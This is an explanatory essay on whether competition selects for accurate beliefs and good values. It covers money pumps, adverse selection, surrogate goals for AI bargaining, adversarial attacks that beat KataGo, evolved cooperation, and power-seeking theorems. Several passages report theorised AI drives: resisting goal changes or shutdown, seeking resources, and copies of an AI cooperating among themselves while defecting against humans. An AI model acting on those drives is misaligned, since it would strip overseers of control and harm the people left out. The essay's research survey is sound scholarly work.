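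An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid a certain kind of money pump by following Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Without this policy, the owner of the egg and the dollar might swap both for the album and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar even though neither swap goes against a preference. The policy rules out the second swap, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar. It blocks every money pump of this kind. It also never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that they contain no cycles and that the agent knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but Thornley points out that the arguments for the other three assume completeness.

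An agent can avoid every sure loss, however, and still miss out on gains. Suppose it cares about art and family records but has no view on how much of one is worth giving up for the other. It has an equal chance of being offered 10 units of art for 1 unit of records or 10 units of records for 1 unit of art. With no preference either way, it may refuse whichever offer comes. But if it decides beforehand to accept either offer, it can expect to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 units of each, which is better by its own standards. An agent that makes such plans will behave as if it had a rate of exchange between art and records, so its preferences become more complete in practice.

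An agent that considers only the offer in front of it will never notice what it has missed, so it has no reason to change, but it will still fall behind rivals that plan ahead. Competition can therefore favour more complete preferences even where Thornley is right that agents don't need them to avoid a sure loss. But any agent that treats a unit of art as worth between 0.1 and 10 units of records will accept both offers, so competition leaves agents' actual values largely open.

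### Trading with someone who knows more

A consistent belief can still lose money. Someone who puts 0.9 on heads for a fair coin will pay 0.90 for a ticket worth 0.50 on average, losing an average of 0.40 a bet. (The relative entropy of this belief is 0.51, which would lower a trader's survival index by the same amount.) But this is not a Dutch book, because the buyer wins half the time. An opponent can also exploit the mistake only if they recognize that the ticket is overpriced. An opponent who thought the probability was 0.95 would buy tickets at 0.90 and lose the same 0.40 on average.

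Adverse selection arises when the people most eager to trade are those who know something the other side doesn't. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, study a dealer who offers to buy or sell a share without knowing which customers are better informed. In a simple version from *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022), the share is worth either 0 or 1, and a certain fraction of customers know which. Suppose both values are equally likely, and the other customers buy half the time and sell half the time. A dealer who bought and sold at 0.50 would break even with them and lose 0.50 to every informed customer. To break even overall, the dealer needs a gap between the two prices:

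| Informed customers | Dealer sells at | Dealer buys at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In the second row, if 100 customers arrive when the share is worth 1, all 20 informed customers buy and so do 40 of the others. If another 100 arrive when it is worth 0, only 40 uninformed customers buy. So 60 of the 100 buyers in total get a share worth 1, and the break-even price is 0.60.

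The dealer's original estimate of 0.50 is calibrated, since half of all such shares are worth 1, but the dealer can still lose money to customers who know which half. The dealer has to estimate what the share is worth given that this customer wants to buy it. After one customer buys, the estimate rises to 0.60, and the next selling price is 0.69. Glosten and Milgrom prove that the dealer's expectations and the informed traders' converge over time, so the dealer learns from better-informed opponents by trading with them.

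The uninformed customers pay for this. When 20% of customers are informed, each uninformed customer loses 0.10 per trade on average, although their beliefs about the share are as good as the dealer's. They trade because they need cash now or want to save for later, which Glosten and Milgrom represent as differences in how much people value the future. If everyone valued the future equally, nobody in the model would trade. The uninformed customers' losses therefore result from both their ignorance and their preferences.

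Trade can also stop if too many customers are informed. Suppose uninformed customers will pay no more than 0.70 and accept no less than 0.30. If half of all customers are informed, the dealer must charge 0.75 to break even, so the uninformed buyers leave. The remaining buyers all know that the share is worth 1, and cutting the price would also lose money. The dealer can't learn from trades that don't happen, so the market stays closed until the information comes out some other way. Better-informed opponents thus push an agent to become more accurate or to stop trading. An agent that stops trading can keep its false beliefs, just as the person who puts 0.9 on heads can keep that belief by never gambling.

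### Threats and hostages

Accurate beliefs do not protect against extortion. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat works only if the target believes the threatener would carry it out. This is often doubtful, because carrying it out may hurt the threatener too. Schelling observed that extortionists employ thugs and sadists, whose threats are believable because they might enjoy the violence. A taste for cruelty can therefore be an advantage in a contest, even though it is not a belief and does not make anyone better informed.

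A hostage can be anything the target cares about and the opponent can harm. Suppose stealing a painting costs a thief 2. Dana would pay up to 100 to get her painting back, and Emil would pay up to 1 for his. A thief who knows this will steal Dana's painting, threaten to burn it and demand 90, but will leave Emil alone. Dana pays because she correctly believes the thief would burn it. If she were convinced that every thief was bluffing, and thieves knew this, they would have no reason to steal from her.

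Dana ends up with less money than Emil. If the richer collectors survive, and thieves can see what each collector loves, selection works against loving paintings, or at least against showing it. The same is true if the agent cares about counting sand or curing the sick. The disadvantage depends on how easily an opponent can damage what the agent cares about, not on whether it deserves to be loved. An agent that is indifferent to other people gives an opponent no reason to take them hostage, so values that most people would call good can be a weakness here.

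Dana can resist without changing what she loves. She could give a lawyer control of her money, with orders never to pay a ransom, although a thief who doesn't hear about this in time will still burn the painting. A value that others can exploit may also do more good than harm. Kidnappers can exploit parents who love their children, but natural selection still favours parental love because neglected children are more likely to die. Caring about someone can also make a promise believable. Rulers used to exchange hostages to guarantee treaties, and a king who didn't care about his son could not have offered him as one.

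Some researchers propose giving AI agents a decoy goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits Caspar Oesterheld with the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann with the name "surrogate goals" in 2017. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests adding a "meaningless" goal to an agent's utility function in the hope that opponents will threaten that goal instead. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cares about preventing people from burning money. If an opponent carries out a threat to burn some, the agent's owner loses nothing they care about.

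A surrogate goal, such as preventing money from being burnt, has to be about as attractive a target for threats as what the agent's owner values. If the agent cares too little about the surrogate goal, opponents will keep threatening what its owner values. If it cares too much, they will have a more profitable threat than before. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that this balance is hard to find because the two sides often don't know how attractive each threat is to the other.

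### Opponents who mislead

Opponents who profit from a mistake have no reason to correct it, and may try to cause more. The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1978 that animal signals evolve because they change the receiver's behaviour to the sender's advantage, whether or not they are true. An anglerfish dangles a lure that looks like a worm and eats the fish that come to bite it. (Language models that compete for an audience can mislead people too.)

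Dawkins and Krebs later explained why prey may keep falling for such tricks if the enemy is rare. Suppose one "worm" in 1,000 is a lure. A worm is worth 1 to a small fish, and being eaten is as bad as losing 200 worms. A fish that snaps at everything gains an average of 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 200 = 0.799 per worm-like object. A more careful fish inspects each one first and never gets eaten, but 30% of the real worms escape while it looks. It gains only 0.999 × 0.7 = 0.699, so selection favours the fish that snaps at everything, even though lures can fool it.

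### The Go programs

Rare mistakes can also survive in programs that learn by self-play, which means playing huge numbers of games against themselves. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned this way. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure then explores how the game might continue. In ordinary play, KataGo is stronger than any human. When Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 (Kang, 2026, in the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*), he had a two-stone head start and a time advantage, which were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026).

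In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. It won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo used ten million steps, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

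The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Both programs have the same goal, so KataGo loses because of a false belief.

The program that beats KataGo doesn't understand Go better, since it loses to human amateurs. It has learned how KataGo will respond in certain positions, and little else. Competition can therefore reward accurate beliefs about an opponent rather than about the game. A Go expert on the research team learned the program's strategy from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

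In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real programs learn only about positions that come up. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, so the network has too little data to learn how to handle them. Both sides in self-play share this weakness, so training gives neither a reason to create positions that would expose it.

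KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer. They found new attacks against all three:

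| Defence | New attack | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, 2023 version | Tricks it into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
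| Different type of network | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The program that went through nine rounds almost always beat the attackers it had trained against, and the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 search steps. But training on some rings did not teach the programs to handle rings in general, which human amateurs learn easily. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asks whether KataGo has one or two bugs or "a huge field of miscalibrations". The new attacks suggest the second, and KataGo's developer says there is an enormous number of different ring fights.

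Self-play leaves similar gaps in other games. In a cooperative game described in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. It relied on the two players circling each other clockwise. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) found that agents trained by self-play in poker and other games do badly when an adversary removes carefully chosen options. In one family of poker games, the adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a small version to 4.8 times in the largest.

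More demanding opponents can correct more errors. In *GPT-Red* (2026), language models trained against an attacker that kept learning became steadily better at resisting malicious instructions in tests outside their training, and ended up more robust than models trained against a fixed attacker. But such opponents require a lot of computing power. Tseng and colleagues report that in the nine rounds of Go training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them.

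## Does competition select for cooperation and other social values?

An opponent can exploit what an agent cares about, but an agent's values can also change how others treat it. People are more likely to pay a thug who enjoys violence and to trade with someone who hates cheating. Competition could therefore favour some social values over others.

In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a way to study which preferences competition favors, which Güth later named the indirect evolutionary approach. Agents do whatever they prefer, given what they expect others to do. Their actions determine their material payoffs, such as food, money or children, and preferences that lead to higher payoffs become more common. Generosity, for example, will spread only if generous agents end up with more than selfish ones. In *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (2023), the economist Ingela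 Alger reviews three decades of this research and points out that preferences, unlike fixed habits, can guide people in situations that none of their ancestors faced.

### Visible and hidden values

In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents meet and each decides whether to cooperate or defect. One agent's material payoff depends on both choices:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
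| Defect | 5 | 1 |

An egoist wants only its own material payoff, so it defects whatever it expects the other to do. Two egoists therefore get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

Suppose some agents also feel guilt, and defecting against a cooperator feels as bad to them as losing 3. They prefer mutual cooperation, worth 3, to exploiting a cooperator, which is worth 5 − 3 = 2 to them. But they feel no guilt about defecting against a defector, which gets them 1 instead of 0, so they defect if they expect the other agent to defect.

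If everyone can see who feels guilt, guilt-prone agents can cooperate with each other and defect against egoists. They earn 3 when they meet each other and 1 when they meet egoists, who always earn 1. When a share p of the population is guilt-prone and meetings are random, guilt-prone agents earn 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p on average. Guilt therefore spreads from any starting share, though slowly at first. At a share of 1%, guilt-prone agents average 1.02 and egoists 1. Guilt spreads only if guilt-prone agents expect each other to cooperate, because two who expected each other to defect would both defect.

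If nobody can see anyone's values, agents who always cooperate earn 3p on average, where p is their share of the population, and egoists earn 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. The egoists always earn more, so the cooperators die out.

Guilt-prone agents can last longer, because they stop cooperating when they expect too many egoists. If they expect a partner to cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p to them and defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p), so they cooperate only if p is at least 1/2. Egoists gain on them until the guilt-prone share falls below half. After that, guilt-prone agents with accurate beliefs defect like everyone else, and everyone earns 1, so guilt can persist as a neutral trait that doesn't affect what anyone does. Guilt-prone agents who overestimate how many others will cooperate continue to be exploited and die out, so competition in this case eliminates guilt only in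 agents who also hold a false belief.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved general results of this kind in 2007, for games with a limited number of options. If agents can see one another's preferences, egoism is unstable whenever two egoists earn less than they would if both chose some other action. Alger and Weibull explain in *Homo Moralis* (2012) that if preferences are hidden and meetings are random, a stable population behaves as egoists would. Both results are about behaviour, so they are compatible with any values that lead to the same actions.

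### Emotions as commitments

Real people can only partly see one another's values. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can work as commitments because they are hard to hide or fake. Suppose a bicycle is worth 200, and its owner would lose 300 in wages by going to court to recover it from a thief. A calm owner won't sue, so a thief who knows this can safely steal the bicycle. An owner angry enough to sue anyway would lose the 300 after a theft, but thieves who know about her temper won't steal her bicycle.

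Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, reached a similar conclusion about people who retaliate even when it is too late to prevent the damage. In his model, people with an incentive to retaliate reproduce more.

If thieves can't tell angry owners from calm ones, they will steal from both. The angry owner will lose 300 and the calm one only 200. But if thieves know that enough owners are angry, they may stop stealing, and calm owners will be just as safe as angry ones. Anger is then a neutral trait, at least until there are so few angry owners that theft becomes worthwhile again.

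Agents can also fake the visible signs of a value. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) notes that results which depend on visible preferences are vulnerable to mimics, agents who signal that they want to cooperate and then defect. In the dilemma above, suppose guilt-prone agents recognise a mimic with probability d. A rare mimic among them earns 5 if unrecognised and 1 if recognised, an average of 5 − 4d. The guilt-prone agents earn 3 with each other, so mimics spread unless they are recognised more than half the time.

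### How rivals respond

Values can also influence opponents to varying degrees. In the earlier example of two firms, the price is 12 minus their total output, and each earns 16 if both have accurate beliefs and want only profit. Suppose the first firm's owner also enjoys selling, and values each sale at 3 on top of the profit. If the second firm knows this, the first will produce 6 units and the second 3, and the first will earn 18. The first firm's false belief that its rival would produce nothing had the same effect, so selection would not favour that false belief over the taste for selling.

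A much weaker taste for sales also raises profit. If the owner values each sale at only 0.3, the firm produces 4.2 units instead of 4. Its profit would fall slightly, to 15.96, if the rival did not react. But the rival cuts its output to 3.9, and the first firm earns 16.38.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove in *What to maximize if you must* that in almost every game where players can adjust their actions by small amounts and see one another's preferences, competition does not produce a population that cares only about material payoffs. Preferences can depart from material payoffs through altruism, spite, concern for status or in almost any other way, and a small departure in one direction or the other nearly always helps the player. This is because the departure has a negligible direct effect on the player's payoff, while the opponent's reaction to it has a larger one. The result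 conflicts with Friedman's argument that competition leaves only firms that act as if they were maximising returns, at least for firms with few enough rivals to influence them.

The theorem requires players to see each other's preferences, but Heifetz and colleagues also give an example with the same result in which players see them with some error. A departure from maximizing one's own payoff can help one player and still hurt everyone once it spreads. If both firms' owners come to value sales for their own sake, the extra value they place on each unit sold settles at 2.4, and each firm earns 11.52 instead of the 16 it would earn if both owners cared only about profit.

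Whether selection favours kindness or spite depends on the task. Alger describes pairs of people who each choose how much effort to make. If one makes effort x and the other makes effort y, the first receives (10 + k × y) × x − x². When k is negative, as it is when two people fish in the same lake, one person's effort makes the other's less productive. When k is positive, as in teamwork, each makes the other more productive. Suppose people can see how much weight others give to their partner's payoff, with a negative weight for spite. The only stable weight is k/(2 − k):

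| Task | Stable weight on the other's payoff | Payoff if everyone is selfish | Payoff at the stable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing (k = −1/2) | −0.2 | 16 | 15.6 |
| Teamwork (k = 1/2) | 0.33 | 44.4 | 46.9 |

A spiteful person fishes more, which leads the other person to fish less. In teamwork, an altruist works harder, and so does their partner. Alger speculates that evolution may have made families more generous where people hunted whales together than where they farmed.

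### Meeting one's own kind

Cooperation can also spread when agents can't see each other's values, as long as cooperators often meet other cooperators. Relatives tend to share values, and so do people who grew up in the same village or religion. Suppose an agent meets its own type in a share r of its meetings and meets others at random the rest of the time. A rare agent who always cooperates in a population of egoists then earns 3 with probability r and 0 otherwise, an average of 3r. The egoists earn 1, so cooperators can invade if r is greater than 1/3.

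A rare egoist among cooperators earns 1 with probability r and 5 otherwise, or 5 − 4r on average. The cooperators earn 3, so egoists can't spread if r exceeds 1/2. Between the two thresholds, both types persist. At r = 0.4, for example, the population settles at one third cooperators and two thirds egoists, and both earn 1.8. If each child copies the values of one parent at random, a full sibling of a child with a rare value will share it half the time, so r is 1/2, exactly the second threshold.

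Alger and Weibull looked for the preferences that would be stable in such conditions, with almost no restrictions on what people might want. They found a mixture of selfishness and a kind of morality, and called people who have it *Homo moralis*. Such a person maximises

(1 − κ) × own payoff, given what the other person does + κ × own payoff if the other person did the same

Here κ is the degree of morality, from 0 to 1. A person with κ = 0 is an egoist, and a person with κ = 1 follows a version of Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. In a large population with hidden preferences, the stable degree of morality equals r, because a rare newcomer's average payoff is also a mixture. A share r of its meetings are with others who act as it does, and the rest are with the existing population. If κ equals r, the existing population already does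 what maximises that average, so newcomers who behave differently can't do better.

In the dilemma, a *Homo moralis* never cooperates if r is below 1/4 and always does if r is above 2/3. In between, it cooperates with probability (4r − 1)/(1 + r), which is 43% at r = 0.4. These thresholds differ from 1/3 and 1/2 because agents can now cooperate some of the time instead of only always or never. At r = 0.3, an agent who always cooperates earns 0.9 among egoists and can't invade, but one who cooperates a third of the time earns 1.03 and can.

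This kind of morality differs from altruism. Suppose two hunters can each catch a hare alone, worth 1, or catch a stag together, worth 2 to each, and both currently hunt hares. An altruist has no reason to switch, because hunting a stag alone would leave him with nothing and would not help his partner. A *Homo moralis* with κ = 0.6 gives a weight of 0.4 to what happens if only she switches and 0.6 to what would happen if both did. Hunting a stag is therefore worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to her, which is more than 1, so she switches. People with "good" values can thus behave differently, and Alger finds that in this game the moral preference is stable while the altruistic one may not be.

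These results assume that agents meet at random. When agents can choose their partners, neither selfish preferences nor a concern for the pair's total payoff is sure to win, according to *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023). Selfish agents have some protection against exploitation, while agents who want the highest total payoff find it easier to keep cooperating.

### Were human values selected for being correct?

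People have many of the values that selection favours in these models. They love their relatives, resent cheats and feel guilty about letting down friends. If such values spread because they helped people survive and reproduce, their spread may not be a reason to think they are right.

In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street argued against moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) summarises her argument: natural selection strongly influenced human values, and there is no reason to believe that knowing independent moral truths would have helped anyone have more descendants, so human values are extremely unlikely to match those truths.

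Dale and Saad compare debunking arguments like this one to the case of a man who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that someone once gave him a pill designed to make him believe it. His belief might still be true, but he no longer has a good reason to hold it.

A forager who thinks a berry is poisonous avoids it, which helps her survive because the berry really is poisonous. But parents who think it is wrong to abandon a child tend to have more surviving children whether or not there are any moral truths. Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that if people lived under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. If Street is right, competition shaped human values without selecting them for being correct.

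Street concluded that moral truths depend on the attitudes of the people who make moral judgements. On that view, the rough match between people's values and the moral truths is no coincidence, because evolution shaped the attitudes those truths depend on.

The philosopher David Enoch replied for the realists in 2011, assuming that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection has led people to value things that promote survival, so if Enoch's assumption is true, their values will be roughly right, even though selection never responded to goodness itself. Critics object that he assumes a moral truth when moral judgements are what is in doubt. Realists can answer that people also have to rely on their eyes to check whether eyesight is reliable. But hostility to outsiders may have promoted survival too, and Enoch's reply would support it as much as parental love unless realists have some other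 way to tell good evolved values from bad ones. Other philosophers object that reasoning like Street's would undermine many beliefs that have nothing to do with morality.

Dale and Saad don't try to settle this dispute, but they argue that it matters for AI developers who want to give their systems human values, because some of those values may not be worth copying. For instance, people might undervalue digital minds only because their ancestors had none to cooperate with.

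A capable AI might also encounter a debunking argument after its training and abandon the values its developers gave it. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could keep such arguments from an advanced system, and they think training it to accept all of them would quickly lead to disaster. They recommend systems that change their values too little rather than too much, as long as humans can correct them later. One proposal is a "parliament" of AIs with different moral views, which would act only when most or all of its members agreed. They admit that this would work badly for tasks such as motorway driving, where doing nothing can be as dangerous as doing the wrong thing.

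### Could competing AIs develop recognisable values?

If competition gave humans their social values, it might do the same for AIs. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, made this case in a talk at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. He was responding to the writer Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch", which describes how competition can destroy everything people value. For AIs that can copy themselves quickly, the worry is that those seeking only power and resources will outcompete those with any other aim.

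Millidge answers that human values came from fierce competition. Friends help each other through bad times, curiosity leads people to learn useful things, and anger and envy discourage cheating and large differences in power. He also points out that competition among plankton has not produced one perfect species. As a species becomes common, others evolve ways to exploit or resist it, so many species survive.

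He does not think that such values will evolve everywhere, and he lists the conditions they need. He also considers how AIs might fail to meet them:

| Condition | Why it matters | What could be different for AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Similar power | Groups can stop any one member from taking over | One AI might become stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from trade | Cooperation leaves both sides better off | AIs that each want only one thing may have little to trade |
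| A need to prevent cheating | Many human values exist to punish it | AIs that could read one another's thoughts might make cheating impossible |
| Memory and reputation | Agents who cheat lose future partners | AIs may remember more than humans do |
| Good communication | Agents can make agreements | AIs could exchange their internal states directly |
| Limited computation | Agents rely on general rules such as "don't steal" | AIs might calculate in each case whether stealing would pay |

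Memory shows how such a condition works. Suppose that after each round of the dilemma, the same two agents meet again with probability δ, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) on average. Defecting brings 5 now and 1 in each later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) on average, so cooperation is better if δ is above 1/2. The same threshold applies to recognising a mimic and to cooperators resisting egoists, because in all three cases the relevant probability is the chance that a defector gets 1 instead of 5.

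But an egoist with accurate beliefs will also cooperate when δ is above 1/2. One reader of Millidge's talk objected that cooperation for the sake of some other goal is not real friendship, because it ends as soon as it stops being useful. If δ falls to 0.4, defecting is worth 5.67 and continued cooperation only 5, so the egoist will defect, while someone who values the friendship enough will keep cooperating. As long as δ stays above 1/2, the two behave identically and selection favours neither. Competition can therefore produce a lot of cooperation without producing agents who care about one another.

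Some evidence suggests that selfishness can be a disadvantage even in repeated games. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) finds that a population of learners who care only about their own payoffs is unstable. In its examples, two selfish players could also have sustained the payoffs that the less selfish learners reached, so the learners' values may have helped them find a good arrangement rather than made a new one possible.

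Unlike humans, AIs might also be able to inspect one another's code or internal states. Millidge expects this to make deception much harder, and it would make values visible, as in the first version of the dilemma. An AI that cared about its partners could then show that it would keep cooperating even if δ fell, which would give others a reason to choose it over an egoist. But Millidge recognises that if AIs could not cheat at all, they would no longer need many of the values that humans use to prevent cheating. With enough computing power, they might not need general moral rules either.

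Even if AIs develop social values, they might apply them only to one another. Humans cooperate mostly with others of similar power, and another reader pointed to how humans have treated other species. Millidge agreed that cooperation among AIs "doesn't have to involve humans". He suggests that developers should align as many AIs as possible, so that the aligned ones can band together against the rest. He also suggests that people should try to connect their brains directly to the AIs' society.

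Copying makes it even easier for AIs to leave humans out of their cooperation. An AI that deals mostly with copies of itself has an r close to 1, so Alger and Weibull's model predicts that the copies will cooperate almost completely. If the copies can also recognize one another, they can each earn 3 by cooperating among themselves and still defect against humans.

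## Do capable agents converge on the same goals?

Safety, knowledge and money seem to help an agent in almost any environment, while guilt and generosity help only in some. An agent has to stay in working order whether it wants to count sand or cure malaria. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. If he is right, agents with different goals may behave alike for a long time, and while they do, competition cannot favour one goal over another.

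### Shared means

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) listed tendencies he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. They would try to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Almost all would also resist changes to their goals. A machine with the goal of making paperclips, for example, can predict that there will be fewer paperclips if someone gives it a different goal. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" because they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

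Bostrom gives a similar list in *The Superintelligent Will*: self-preservation, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. In a later book he gave the example of an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It would have a reason to turn as much matter as possible into computers and to remove anyone who might interfere.

Neither of them claimed that final goals converge. The AI that calculates pi and the one that makes paperclips would both try to get electricity, but they would still use it for different ends.

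### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function represents the agent's final goal by assigning a number to each state. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible, so it represents perfect planning.

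"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. It measures an agent's power in a given state by the reward an optimal agent could collect from that state onward, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets an average of 1/2 per period. An agent that can settle in the best of two states gets 2/3, and one that can settle in the best of three gets 3/4.

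The main theorems rest on a symmetry, which a small example can show. An agent can go left, to a state in which it stays switched off forever, or right, where it can settle in either of two other states. It cares only about its average reward in the long run. Any three different rewards, such as 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to the three states in six ways, each of which is a reward function. The highest reward falls on the switched-off state in two of these and on a state to the right in the other four, so going right is optimal for four of the six reward functions. With 99 states on the right, it would be optimal for 99% of them.

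The proof takes any reward function that makes going left optimal and swaps the reward of the switched-off state with that of a state on the right, which makes going right optimal. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has at least one counterpart that favours staying on. Turner and colleagues prove that the same holds in any environment where one set of options contains a copy of another. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

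"Most" here means most of the ways to shuffle the rewards, counting each equally. But designers don't choose goals at random. Someone who wants a machine that shuts down on request needs only one suitable reward function, however many unsuitable ones exist. Turner and colleagues recognise this, though they suspect that such a function may be hard to specify.

They also give an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3, but with random rewards the action leading to more power is optimal only a third of the time. The theorems also don't apply directly to real AI systems, which rarely plan perfectly and can't see everything around them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) removes the need for perfect planning by extending the results to a wide range of ways to make decisions, including any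 that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. Turner and colleagues stress that their work does not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### How strong is the convergence?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks the case for convergence is weak. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because trying would take up their lives and probably fail. If an AI's only goal is to deliver a carton of milk as soon as possible, building up resources first would delay the delivery.

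Gallow then imagines a superintelligence called Sia with randomly chosen desires. No possible future is more likely to please her than any other, and knowing how much she likes one future doesn't help predict how much she likes the rest. So in a single decision between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to seize the world's computers and the other is to dance the Macarena. With three options, each has at least a 25% chance of being her choice, so none can have more than 50%.

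This is consistent with the example of the fork because the two models allow different desires. The agent at the fork cares only about where it ends up, while Sia can also care about how she gets there. She might love calculating pi and hate to interrupt the work, even to collect more computers that would speed it up later.

Gallow still finds three biases:

- Sia tends to leave less to chance. An option with an uncertain result is worth an average of several outcomes to her, so it is less likely to be her favourite. The effect can be small. Suppose her desires follow a bell curve and she has three options, one with a certain result and two that each depend on a coin toss. She chooses the certain one about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%.
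- In many decisions, she tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between two prizes, A and B, or change them, after which she will choose A. That gives three possible outcomes, and two of them require her to keep her desires. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three.
- She tends to choose actions that lead to more choices. If she can take one of ten prizes, offered one a day, she will let the first go by 90% of the time, because nine times out of ten she prefers a later one.

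The last bias resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow shows that it differs from a desire to survive. In one example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills her one time in six but otherwise gives her the same choice again. More of her possible plans begin with roulette than with safety, so if her desires are random, she will probably play. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology, and concludes that only evidence about the desires AI systems actually have can show how dangerous they would be.

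*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further and argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has that one. This may be right about rationality, but an agent that wants paperclips and chooses by expected results will usually foresee that changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips, which gives it a reason not to. Sharadin raises a more basic problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Arguments for convergence say that resources "promote" many goals, and Sharadin doubts that existing accounts of what it means to promote a goal can support those arguments.

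### From random minds to surviving ones

Sia has no rivals, but when agents compete, a tendency that is rare among possible minds can become common among the survivors. Suppose that agents who gather resources start with 1% of a population's wealth and increase it by 2% each period, while everyone else's wealth stays the same. After 500 periods the gatherers' wealth has grown about 20,000-fold, and they own 99.5% of the total. So Gallow could be right that most possible minds have no particular interest in resources, and the few that do could still end up with nearly all of them.

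The same is true of survival. Many possible minds would choose to play Russian roulette, but after 20 rounds only about 2.6% of them would still be alive.

So selection favours gathering resources and staying alive, even if few agents do so at first. But an agent may gather resources because it enjoys having them or because it plans to use them later for another goal, such as counting grains of sand, and we can't tell which from its behaviour while it is still saving. Bostrom's list of convergent means therefore suggests what competition will favour, but not what the survivors will eventually do with their resources.

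### Stealing strategies

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) named the hopeful side of this idea, the assumption that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy others use to gain influence, and so have no inherent disadvantage. If an AI whose goal is to make paperclips can get rich by building factories, an AI whose goal is to help people flourish can build factories too. The two need to act differently only at the end, when they use their wealth to pursue their goals.

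The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never harms a player's position. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy as if going second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

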